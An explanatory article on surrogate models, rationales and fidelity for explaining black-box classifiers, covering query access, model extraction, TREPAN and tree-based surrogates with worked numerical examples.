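# Surrogate models of black-box classifiers and rationales for text classification

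## What surrogate models and rationales are

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the outputs of a more complicated one. People build surrogates to get a readable description of a classifier whose workings they cannot see or follow. A decision tree with a dozen branches may give nearly the same answers as a neural network with millions of parameters. A rationale is a short selection of words from a text that a person or program offers as the basis for a classifier's decision about that text. Both are brief substitutes for a long computation, and either may be easy to read but misdescribe the classifier.

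### Classifiers and black boxes

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a class. If x is a film review, f(x) might be "positive" or "negative". Most classifiers first compute a probability and then apply a threshold, such as labelling a review "positive" if its probability of being positive is at least 0.5. This loses information, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same class, as Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. Researchers who want to keep the difference often work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two outcomes. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have log-odds of about −2.2, 0 and 2.2. Log-odds can take any value, which makes them easier than probabilities to fit with a linear formula.

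*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses "black box" for a system whose internal logic is hidden from the user. Sometimes the owner hides it, as Northpointe did with the formula behind COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica still showed that, among people who did not reoffend, Black people had received high-risk scores twice as often as white people. In medicine, commercial prediction models are often available only through an interface that returns predictions, according to *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026). Most users of the largest language models receive text and, at best, the log-probabilities of a handful of likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael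 and colleagues, 2026). The Claude and GPT-5 families return no log-probabilities.

An outsider in this position has only query access, meaning they can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. This is less access than the owner has, but more than a file of past decisions would give, because the outsider can change one detail of a case and see whether the output changes.

Other models are black boxes only because they are too large to understand. A hospital may have every parameter of its own neural network and still not know why it gave one patient a high risk. Methods that need only queries work here too, so the term "black box" covers both cases.

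### Surrogates, fidelity and accuracy

To build a surrogate g, one collects a set of inputs, records f's output for each, and trains g on the resulting pairs. The inputs may or may not be the ones f was trained on (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding surrogate explanations*). The surrogate is a type of model that people can read, such as a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a linear formula. However, a very deep tree or a linear formula with hundreds of terms can be as hard to understand as f. Because g is trained to match f's outputs even when they are wrong, the true classes of the inputs are not used.

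Fidelity measures how closely the outputs of g match those of f on stated inputs. When the outputs are labels, it is the share of inputs on which g(x) = f(x). If the two models give the same label to 184 of 200 reviews, fidelity is 0.92. The inputs need to be stated because the same two models might agree on nearly all ordinary reviews but on few sarcastic ones. Burger therefore defines fidelity relative to an explicit distribution of inputs, which may differ from the distribution of the data used to fit g.

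For numerical outputs such as log-odds, exact agreement is too much to ask, and the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − m)²

Here m is the mean of f's outputs. The numerator is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared differences between f's outputs and m. Suppose f gives four reviews log-odds of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and g gives them 1.5, 1, −0.5 and −2. The squared errors are 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0, which sum to 0.5. Since m is 0, the denominator is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and R² is 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95. A surrogate that always returned m would score 0, and one with a larger total squared error would score below 0.

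*When stakes are high* (2020) describes R² as the percentage of the black box's variance that the surrogate captures. It reports an average of 90% across six datasets for linear-type surrogates of a gradient boosting machine (a model that adds up many small decision trees). Liu and Yang had a language model write surrogates for 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, and measured a mean R² of 0.976 on the log-odds. They didn't need the patients' actual outcomes to calculate this, because R² here compares each surrogate with the model it approximates.

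This is also why a high fidelity score is not evidence that either model is right. Fidelity is calculated the same way as accuracy, as Guidotti and colleagues observe, but with f's predictions in place of the true labels, so the two scores can be far apart.

Suppose a classifier's training data contained the word "terrifying" mostly in complaints. On a test set of 100 reviews, it labels 80 correctly but mislabels as negative 20 favourable reviews of horror films that contain "terrifying". Surrogate A includes the rule "if the review contains 'terrifying', answer negative" and matches the classifier on all 100 reviews, so its fidelity is 1.00 and its accuracy is 0.80. Surrogate B labels every review correctly, so its accuracy is 1.00, but it matches the classifier on only 80 reviews, so its fidelity is 0.80. B is a worse surrogate than A despite being more accurate, because somebody who studied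 B would not learn that the classifier mislabels favourable horror reviews, which is probably the most useful thing to know about it.

A surrogate's accuracy and fidelity also cannot be calculated from each other. If a two-class classifier has an accuracy of 0.80 and the surrogate has a fidelity of 0.90, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on whether the two disagree on inputs that the classifier gets right or wrong. Burger advises assessing accuracy and fidelity separately. Liu and Yang's experiment depends on this distinction. They deliberately reversed the effect of a known risk factor in some of their stroke models, so a surrogate with the medically correct effect would have described those models badly.

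### Rationales, faithfulness and plausibility

Here is a short film review:

> The plot is thin and the middle hour drags, but the two leads are so good together that I forgave all of it. 8/10.

When a classifier labels a film review positive, one possible rationale is a phrase from the review, such as "the two leads are so good together". *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) says that a rationale should consist of short, coherent pieces of text and be enough on its own to produce nearly the same prediction as the whole text. In the paper's example, a beer review with five stars for appearance, the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A rationale saves the reader more reading when the text is longer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets for testing rationales, includes a set of film reviews that average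 774 tokens each.

A rationale in this sense consists of words from the text itself, so it differs from a justification in free prose, which Sun (2026) treats as a separate form of explanation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Many methods select these words using attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. They score every word and keep the highest-scoring ones.

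"Rationale" also refers to the passages that human annotators marked in ERASER as supporting each label. These passages show why a person would call a review positive, but a classifier may have reached that label in a different way.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. The phrase about the two leads is a highly plausible rationale, but it would be unfaithful if the classifier's output depended almost entirely on the "8/10" at the end because most of its training reviews carried a score. A user who trusted the phrase would then not expect the classifier to fail on reviews without scores.

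Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination possibly the worst case when the stakes are high. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, since anyone who could judge it by looking would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations help users perform better does not test it either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

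Two standard tests use the classifier itself to check a rationale. Both involve ablation, the removal or masking of part of an input to see how the output changes. Sufficiency is how well the rationale alone preserves the prediction. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction weakens when the rationale is removed. The example shows why both tests are needed. Given only "the two leads are so good together", the classifier may well predict "positive", so the phrase does well on sufficiency. But it does badly on comprehensiveness, because deleting it hardly changes the prediction when "8/10" is still in the text.

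Neither test is conclusive. Sun warns that deletions can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, or remove useful context along with the rationale, and recommends treating the results as specific diagnostics. Jacovi and Goldberg would give up the search for strictly faithful explanations, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

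### What the two methods have in common

Surrogates and rationales both replace a complex decision with something short enough to read, and both imply predictions about what the classifier will do when the input changes. A decision tree that splits on the word "terrifying" implies that deleting the word will change certain labels. A rationale implies that the classifier's prediction will weaken without the selected words and hold without the others. Anyone with query access can test these claims by changing the input and comparing the classifier's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg treat fidelity as the test of faithfulness that applies when the explanation is itself a model that can make decisions.

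Agreement between a surrogate and a classifier on unaltered inputs is an incomplete test of the surrogate. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models on yes/no questions about short passages to find out whether an open model could stand in for a closed one. For each pair of models, they measured how well the log-odds of one predicted those of the other. Then they deleted the sentences of each prompt one at a time and measured how well the resulting changes matched. The median squared correlation was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deletion. Part of this gap comes from pooling all the questions. It narrows when the comparison holds the correct answer fixed, and it reverses on questions that both models answer correctly. The experiment also used large models as surrogates for one another and did not try to make them readable. Still, it gives good reason to check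 a surrogate on altered inputs before reading its terms as the classifier's reasons.

Explanations also differ in the range of inputs they cover. A global surrogate is meant to copy the classifier over all the inputs it is likely to receive, and a local surrogate only near one input. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between fidelity, complexity and coverage. A straight line can't match the whole of a curved boundary between two classes, but it may follow one short stretch very well. So a local surrogate can be simpler at the same fidelity, or more faithful at the same size, but it doesn't describe how the classifier treats inputs elsewhere. It may even contradict a surrogate fitted over a wider area. When Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted a surrogate to a small neural network over a wide area around one point, the coefficient of one feature was positive, and when they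 narrowed the area, it was negative. Neither sign is wrong, because each describes the classifier over a different area. A rationale is always local, since it concerns one decision about one text.

The other main division is between post hoc methods, which explain a finished classifier, and classifiers that are interpretable by design. The surrogates described so far are post hoc. For tables of numbers, a classifier that is interpretable by design can be a small decision tree. For text, it usually combines a selector, which picks the rationale, with a predictor, which receives only the selected words and returns the class. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) agree that high-stakes applications should use models that are interpretable by design where possible. They accept that more complex models often predict better and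 then need post hoc explanations, which can be misleading or unstable.

Researchers disagree about how much the built-in kind guarantees. DeYoung and colleagues write that passing only extracted snippets to the classifier gives faithful explanations by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as only a claim until someone has verified it. The more cautious position seems right for text. The omitted words cannot have reached the predictor, but the selector processed the whole review, and nothing in the design explains why it selected those particular words.

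Research on surrogate models and research on rationales developed separately at first. In the 1990s, Sebastian Thrun extracted if-then rules from trained neural networks, and Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik extracted decision trees with the TREPAN algorithm. By 2007, Omar Zaidan and colleagues were training text classifiers with rationales marked by annotators. The two lines of work converged in 2016, when Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, which fits a small surrogate around a single input, and Lei and colleagues trained a network to select its own rationales without learning from human-marked ones. ERASER then provided common datasets and measures. In Liu and Yang's study of November 2026, the language model GPT-6 Astra did the querying and wrote the surrogates, which had a median length of 128 terms.

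## Querying a black box

Someone with only query access to a classifier chooses which inputs to submit and how many, but the classifier's owner decides what form the answers take.

### What a query returns

The least informative answer is a label alone, which does not show how close the input is to the boundary between the classes. Even the labels of all possible inputs would not determine the classifier's scores. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), a study of how to copy neural networks from their labels, notes that multiplying every class's score by the same positive number leaves all the labels unchanged.

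A probability is worth much more. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this with logistic regression, a classifier whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the input's d features plus a constant. If a query returns the probability p, it yields the equation

w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b = log(p / (1 − p))

The person asking knows the x's and p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the constant b. Solving for them takes d + 1 queries, as long as no equation follows from the others. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and their copies gave the same label as the original on every input they tested. Using only labels, they could still match the original on more than 99% of the input space for several types of model, but some of these attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

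Some services also return a counterfactual, which is the nearest input that would have received a different decision. Vidal and Ferry report that one counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear classifier. If "nearest" means straight-line distance, the line from the input to the counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, so the counterfactual gives both the boundary's position and its orientation.

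Seeing more than a classifier's labels helps with some questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to audit small classifiers with varying levels of access. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For the larger auditing networks, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while adding raw scores and hidden layers to the predictions cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Another task was to detect when a developer had substituted the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only labels did no better than chance, however many queries they made, because a substituted label looks exactly like a genuine one.

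### Log-odds from two log-probabilities

The few log-probabilities that some language-model services return are an intermediate case. They are enough to calculate the log-odds of two answers. The model computes a score z_t for every token t in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Taking logarithms gives

log P(t) = z_t − C, where C = log Σ_s exp(z_s)

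C depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary, so a user who sees only a handful of log-probabilities cannot calculate it. But C is the same for every token. It therefore cancels, as Chlenski and colleagues point out, when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log P("true") − log P("false") = z_true − z_false

Suppose a service reports log-probabilities of −0.36 for "true" and −1.61 for "false", or probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.20. The log-odds are 1.25, regardless of how the model divided the remaining 0.10 among other tokens.

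An answer can take several forms, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", so Chlenski and colleagues added up the probabilities of nine variants of each label before taking the logarithm. Cases where the short list contains no variant of one of the answers are harder to handle. They left these cases out for yes/no questions, and for questions with more options they substituted a value slightly below the lowest log-probability they had observed. An answer is most likely to be missing when the model is nearly certain of the other one, so leaving these cases out tends to remove the most confident predictions, while substitution uses a guess in place of the missing log-probability.

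### Where queries come from

Real data, such as past loan applications or published reviews, is the obvious source of queries because it contains realistic cases in their natural proportions. But an outsider may have little of it, and it seldom includes two cases that differ in only one detail.

One way to get more data is to fit a distribution to the real data and sample from it, but the samples are only as realistic as the distribution. Burger took records from a US census dataset and sampled around each one from a normal distribution, with a spread estimated from the data. About 73% of the samples were physically impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. This is expected for a person who has neither, because a normal distribution centred on zero gives a negative number half the time, so at least one of two independent values will be negative three times in four.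 Preserving the correlations between features did not help, but resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible cases.

Altered copies of a single input show how a particular change affects the output. Chlenski and colleagues made such queries by deleting sentences. LIME alters many features at once, each independently of the others. KernelSHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, replaces some of the input's values with values from other records, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes.

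A query can also depend on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant with an income of $20,000 and approves an otherwise identical one with $60,000. If there is a single threshold between the two, querying the midpoint and halving the interval each time will locate it to within $10 in 12 queries. Tramèr and colleagues used searches like this to extract decision trees from commercial services, and Vidal and Ferry link the approach to active learning, in which a learning algorithm selects the examples to be labelled. However, adaptive queries cluster around the boundary, so measuring a surrogate's fidelity on ordinary inputs requires a separate sample.

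### Inputs unlike the training data

An input can be possible and still be unlike anything the classifier was trained on. In a breast cancer dataset that Burger used, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.998. Varying the two independently produces nuclei whose perimeter does not fit their radius, even though each value is ordinary by itself. Burger set an anomaly threshold that about 10% of real records would exceed. 66% of these samples exceeded it, compared with 12% when the sampling preserved the correlation. LIME's own sampling had a similar problem on six features of the census data. Only 0.2% of its samples were physically impossible, but 35.9% counted as anomalous, compared with 10.1% of real records.

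Deleting words has the same effect on text, as Sun warned. If one removes half the words of the film review quoted earlier at random, the result might be:

> The is thin the hour drags, the leads together I all it.

If randomly deleting words from a text changes a classifier's output, the cause may be the missing words or the broken grammar, and the output alone doesn't show which. *LIME-LLM* (2026) treats this as a basic flaw of random deletion and fills the gaps with fluent text instead.

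Training shapes a classifier's outputs on inputs like the training examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls its behaviour on other inputs extrapolation, and a surrogate fitted there may accurately describe behaviour that never occurs in use. Because LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs, a dishonest owner can make a biased model look harmless in their explanations, according to work cited in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Generating more realistic queries helps, but the model that generates them also has to be checked.

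Unrealistic queries are appropriate when the goal is to test how a classifier handles strange inputs. They also do no harm when the classifier applies the same known formula to every input, which is why random inputs worked so well against logistic regression.

### How many queries are enough

Fidelity on labels is a proportion, so one can estimate it from a random sample, just as a pollster estimates support for a party. Suppose a surrogate's true fidelity is p, and its fidelity on n independently drawn inputs is q. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error:

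P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and n is 3.689/0.005, which rounds up to 738. If the surrogate matches the classifier on 680 of the 738 inputs, its fidelity is probably between 87% and 97%. An error of at most 1 point would take 18,445 queries, because n is proportional to 1/ε². The number of queries does not depend on how many features or parameters the classifier has. The calculation assumes that the inputs come from the distribution of interest and are not in the surrogate's training data.

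Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a classifier does something odd on 1 input in 1,000, the probability that 1,000 random queries all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 738 queries, it is 48%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one example requires 2,995 queries. A surrogate that ignores the behaviour can still have a fidelity of 99.9%, so a high score does not rule it out. Someone who suspects a particular fault is better off writing queries that would trigger it, such as favourable reviews containing "terrifying".

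### Finding the features that determine the output

Queries can also identify the few features that largely determine a classifier's output. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define the relevance of a set of features K as the probability that the classifier gives two inputs the same label, where the first is drawn at random and the second is drawn with the same values for the features in K but new values for all the others.

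For example, a model might grant a loan only if income is high and debt is low, where half of applicants meet each condition, independently. If K contains only income, two applicants with low income always get the same label, because both are refused. Two applicants with high income get the same label with probability 0.5, because each is accepted half the time. The relevance of income is therefore 0.75. The relevance is 1 for income and debt together and 0.625 for no features.

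To find the best set without trying them all, the algorithm uses a Fourier expansion, which writes the classifier as a sum of terms that each involve certain features. Let a be +1 for high income and −1 for low, let b be +1 for low debt and −1 for high, and let the output f be +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. Then

f = −½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab

The squares of the coefficients sum to 1. The relevance of K is (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that involve only features in K. For income, those terms are −½ and ½a, so W is 0.5 and the relevance is again 0.75.

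With many features, the algorithm has too many terms to estimate one by one, so it sorts them into groups. It estimates the total squared weight of each group from pairs of queries that share some feature values and differ in others. It discards the groups with little weight and splits the rest until it has isolated the large coefficients. Then it drops the features that contribute little and compares every remaining set of up to k features. Koriche and Bounia prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the set it returns is within ε of the best possible for that size.

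The proof assumes two classes, features with a finite number of values, and an input distribution in which the features are independent and every value has some chance of occurring. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the best set of three features was whether the person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. If the two age features are treated as independent, some queries describe people who are both over 31 and under 25.

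The experiments compared the Fourier method with a greedy search that adds whichever single feature helps most at each step. Greedy search fails when features matter only in combination. On an artificial classifier built this way, with sets of three or more features, it picked a distracting feature and then stopped in 28 of 30 runs, while the Fourier method found the right set every time. The difference was much smaller for neural networks trained on nine real datasets. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211, but the greedy search's relevance was always within 0.018 of the best.

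The theorem guarantees much less than this. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, and relevance cannot fall below 0.5. In the COMPAS example, where the best set has a relevance of 0.86, the guarantee would therefore allow a set that is almost worthless. They also used only a hundredth of the samples that the proof requires. Even so, the Fourier method made between 40 million and 40 billion queries per run, compared with 50,000 to 2 million for the greedy search. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the minimum price that Tramèr and colleagues found at Google in 2016, a run would cost $20,000 to $20 million with the Fourier method and $25 to $1,000 with the greedy search. The Fourier method is realistic for anyone who can run the classifier on their own hardware. An outsider who pays per query would usually do better with the greedy search, unless they have reason to suspect strong interactions.

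### Checking somebody else's local explanations

Sometimes a model's owner supplies the explanations, and outsiders want to know whether they are true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a hypothetical company that screens job applications and explains each decision. A group of applicants pool their data, decisions and explanations. Each explanation consists of a local surrogate and the region around the applicant that it is meant to cover. An explanation fails if the surrogate disagrees with the company's model on more than a chosen share of that region, and the group wants to estimate how often this happens.

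To test an explanation, the group needs other applicants who fall inside its region. The number of applicants required therefore depends on λ, the share of all applicants in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this number grows roughly as 1/λ. With substantially fewer applicants, any auditing method will be wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. They also give a method whose requirement grows as 1/λ, so the bound is close to the best possible.

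These regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the middle sphere belongs to one class and the inner and outer spheres belong to the other. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one point in a billion. The example is artificial, but they expect explanations of image classifiers to be similarly local. An explanation could also pass the audit by matching the model closely and still mislead in some other way.

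The applicants in this setting cannot choose their inputs, but an auditor with query access could sample directly inside a region. 738 queries would then be enough to estimate one explanation's error rate to within 5 percentage points. However, those queries would have to resemble the region's real applicants, and a region that contains one applicant in a billion has hardly any real examples to imitate.

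## Decision trees and rules that copy a whole classifier

Someone who has queried a classifier can fit a global surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time and assigns a class at the end of each path.

### A toy classifier and its copy

Suppose a lender's classifier approves a loan whenever the applicant's income is greater than their debt. Among applicants, income and debt are independent and spread evenly between $0 and $90,000. The best copy that a tree can make with two splits is:

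- If income is at most $30,000, refuse.
- Otherwise, if debt is at most $60,000, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

On a chart of income against debt, the tree and the classifier disagree in three right triangles, each with two sides of 30. Each triangle has an area of 450 out of the chart's 8,100, or 1/18, so the tree's fidelity is 1 − 3/18, or 83%. In two of the triangles, the tree refuses people whom the classifier approves. One contains people with low incomes and even lower debts, such as an income of $20,000 and a debt of $5,000, and the other contains people with high debts and even higher incomes. In the third triangle, the tree approves people whom the classifier refuses because their moderate debts exceed their incomes, such as an income of $40,000 and a debt of $55,000.

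These errors would matter to anyone who used the tree to give advice. According to the tree, an applicant with an income of $20,000 cannot get a loan by paying off debt, but the classifier would approve them as soon as their debt fell below $20,000.

Adding splits helps, but slowly. Each leaf (the end of a path) covers a rectangle on the chart, and the classifier's boundary is a diagonal line, so the tree has to approximate the line with steps. The best possible fidelity with k splits is

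1 − 1/(2(k + 1))

The tree's agreement with the classifier is 75% with one split, 83% with two, 95% with nine and 99% with 49. A linear surrogate would copy the same classifier perfectly with the single test "income − debt > 0". The size a surrogate needs therefore depends on whether its form suits the classifier.

Most algorithms build a tree greedily rather than searching for the best one. They choose the split that best separates the classes, then do the same within each part. Here a greedy algorithm would first split either income or debt at $45,000, and its two-split tree would have a fidelity of about 81%.

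### TREPAN

Ordinary tree algorithms also run short of data. In a dataset of 303 heart patients from Cleveland, four levels of even splits leave about 19 patients in each of the 16 branches, which is too few to choose the next split reliably. A surrogate does not have this problem, because the classifier can label more examples. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) uses this approach in TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a tree from a neural network.

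TREPAN starts by replacing the true label of every training example with the network's label. It then grows the tree from the top. Many tree algorithms finish one branch before they start another, but TREPAN always expands the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. The product is the share of all inputs that reach the node and on which the tree disagrees with the network. If 40% of inputs reach a node with a fidelity of 0.95, its value is 0.02. If 10% reach a node with a fidelity of 0.6, its value is 0.04, so TREPAN splits that one first. The order matters because the user limits the number of splits.

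Before choosing a split, TREPAN collects a minimum number of examples at the node, which Craven and Shavlik set at 1,000. If too few training examples reach the node, TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree and has the network label them. It draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. This ignores correlations between features, so TREPAN may use splits to fit unrealistic inputs, like the cell nuclei whose perimeters did not match their radii.

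A TREPAN split can combine several conditions in an m-of-n test, which holds when at least m of its n conditions are true. For example, a 2-of-3 test might require at least two of chest pain, high cholesterol and age over 60. Writing out a 3-of-5 test with "and" and "or" would take ten combinations. Such tests suit neural networks, whose units add up weighted inputs. To find one, TREPAN starts with the best split on a single feature and tries adding conditions one at a time, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by 1. It keeps the additions that separate the classes better. It does not use the same feature in two of these tests on one path, because generating inputs that satisfy both could become a hard logical problem.

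A node becomes a leaf once the queries show, with 95% confidence, that the classifier gives the same class to at least 95% of the inputs there. If all the answers agree, 59 queries are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 splits.

The experiments with TREPAN used networks with at most one layer of 40 hidden units and compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the true labels. They measured accuracy and fidelity on test examples.

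| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 splits | TREPAN splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

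TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, even though they learned from the network's labels, including the wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant on every dataset except the one on promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins.

The promoter tree also has the lowest fidelity, and it agrees with the true labels more often than with the network. We can calculate from the table what share of the network's mistakes it reproduces. With two classes, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. They disagree on 14.3% of examples, and the network's accuracy is 3.0 points higher, so the network alone is right on 8.65% and the tree alone on 5.65%. The network errs on 9.4% of examples, so both are wrong on the remaining 3.75%, which is 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation for the voting data gives 83%.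 Someone studying the promoter tree to find the network's faults would miss more than half of them, despite the tree's fidelity of 85.7%.

### Sampling from a mixture of Gaussians

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*) generate more realistic inputs than TREPAN does. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the data as several overlapping groups. Each group has one weight, and a normal distribution for every feature. Features are independent within a group, but differences between the groups preserve some of the correlations between features.

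The tests on the path to a node limit each feature i to a range from sᵢ to tᵢ. To sample inputs that satisfy them all, the algorithm gives each group j a new weight proportional to

φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

where φⱼ is the group's original weight, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i in that group, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The product is the probability that a member of the group satisfies the tests. The algorithm picks a group according to the new weights and draws each feature from the part of its normal distribution that lies within the range.

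For example, suppose 60% of patients belong to a group with a mean age of 30 and 40% to a group with a mean age of 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. At a node for patients over 50, 2.3% of the younger group and 84.1% of the older group qualify. Multiplying these fractions by each group's share of patients gives 0.6 × 0.023 = 0.014 and 0.4 × 0.841 = 0.336, so 96% of the samples come from the older group. If that group also has higher blood pressure, the samples will too, whereas TREPAN would draw blood pressure from patients of all ages.

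Every sample drawn this way reaches the node. An earlier method, the "born-again trees" of Leo Breiman and Nong Shang (1996), samples from the whole distribution and discards the inputs that don't reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches it, collecting 1,000 usable samples takes about a million draws.

The algorithm chooses its splits greedily, and Bastani and colleagues prove that the extracted tree converges to T\*, the tree that the same procedure would build from unlimited samples. For any positive ε and δ, with enough samples per node, the extracted tree matches T\* on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. T\* itself may still differ from the classifier. A greedy tree with two splits matches the toy lender on 81% of applicants, and more samples would not change that. The theorem also doesn't give the number of samples needed, and it covers inputs drawn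 from the fitted mixture, which may differ from the real population. It requires that no two splits be exactly tied for best. Income and debt are tied for the toy lender's first split, so two runs could produce trees that look different but are equally faithful.

The extra samples improved fidelity in practice. Bastani and colleagues' trees did better than those of CART, a standard greedy algorithm, on all 12 combinations of dataset and model they tested, though the margins varied a lot. For classification tasks, they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of a surrogate's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. For a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained on 97 prostate cancer patients, their tree scored 0.900 and CART's scored 0.818. For a forest trained on 366 dermatology patients, the scores were 0.970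 and 0.967.

To test stability, they extracted ten trees from a forest that predicts diabetes risk and counted how often corresponding nodes in two trees had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, the share of matching nodes was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for Breiman and Shang's method. With 20,000 samples, it was 0.67 compared with 0.25. This is a large improvement, but even with the larger sample a third of the nodes differed between trees, so it would be unwise to attach much meaning to any single split.

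Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree classified those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest itself behaved this way. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor in the past year who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. The records were consistent with this, since patients in this group with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore withdraw preventive care from people who were benefiting from it. A ranking of features by overall influence would not have revealed the problem, because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40.

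The forest also predicted the patients' actual outcomes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, so even a faithful copy of it is a poor guide to diabetes.

### Rule lists and decision sets

A rule list is a set of if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first rule that applies determines the class. The toy lender's tree, as written above, is also a rule list. Its last line, "otherwise, refuse", applies only to people with incomes above $30,000 and debts above $60,000, but a reader has to read the earlier lines to see this. A decision set has no order, so a reader can understand each rule alone. As a decision set, the same surrogate needs only one rule, "if income is above $30,000 and debt is at most $60,000, approve", with refusal as the default.

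Bastani and colleagues tested how well people understand these forms by asking 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning questions about surrogates, such as whether a certain kind of patient was at high risk. For the diabetes forest, the students answered more accurately with a 31-node tree than with a much smaller rule list (p = 0.02). The order of the rules seems to have been part of the difficulty. When a question required them to notice that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. For a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, the students did about as well with a decision set as with a 15-node tree.

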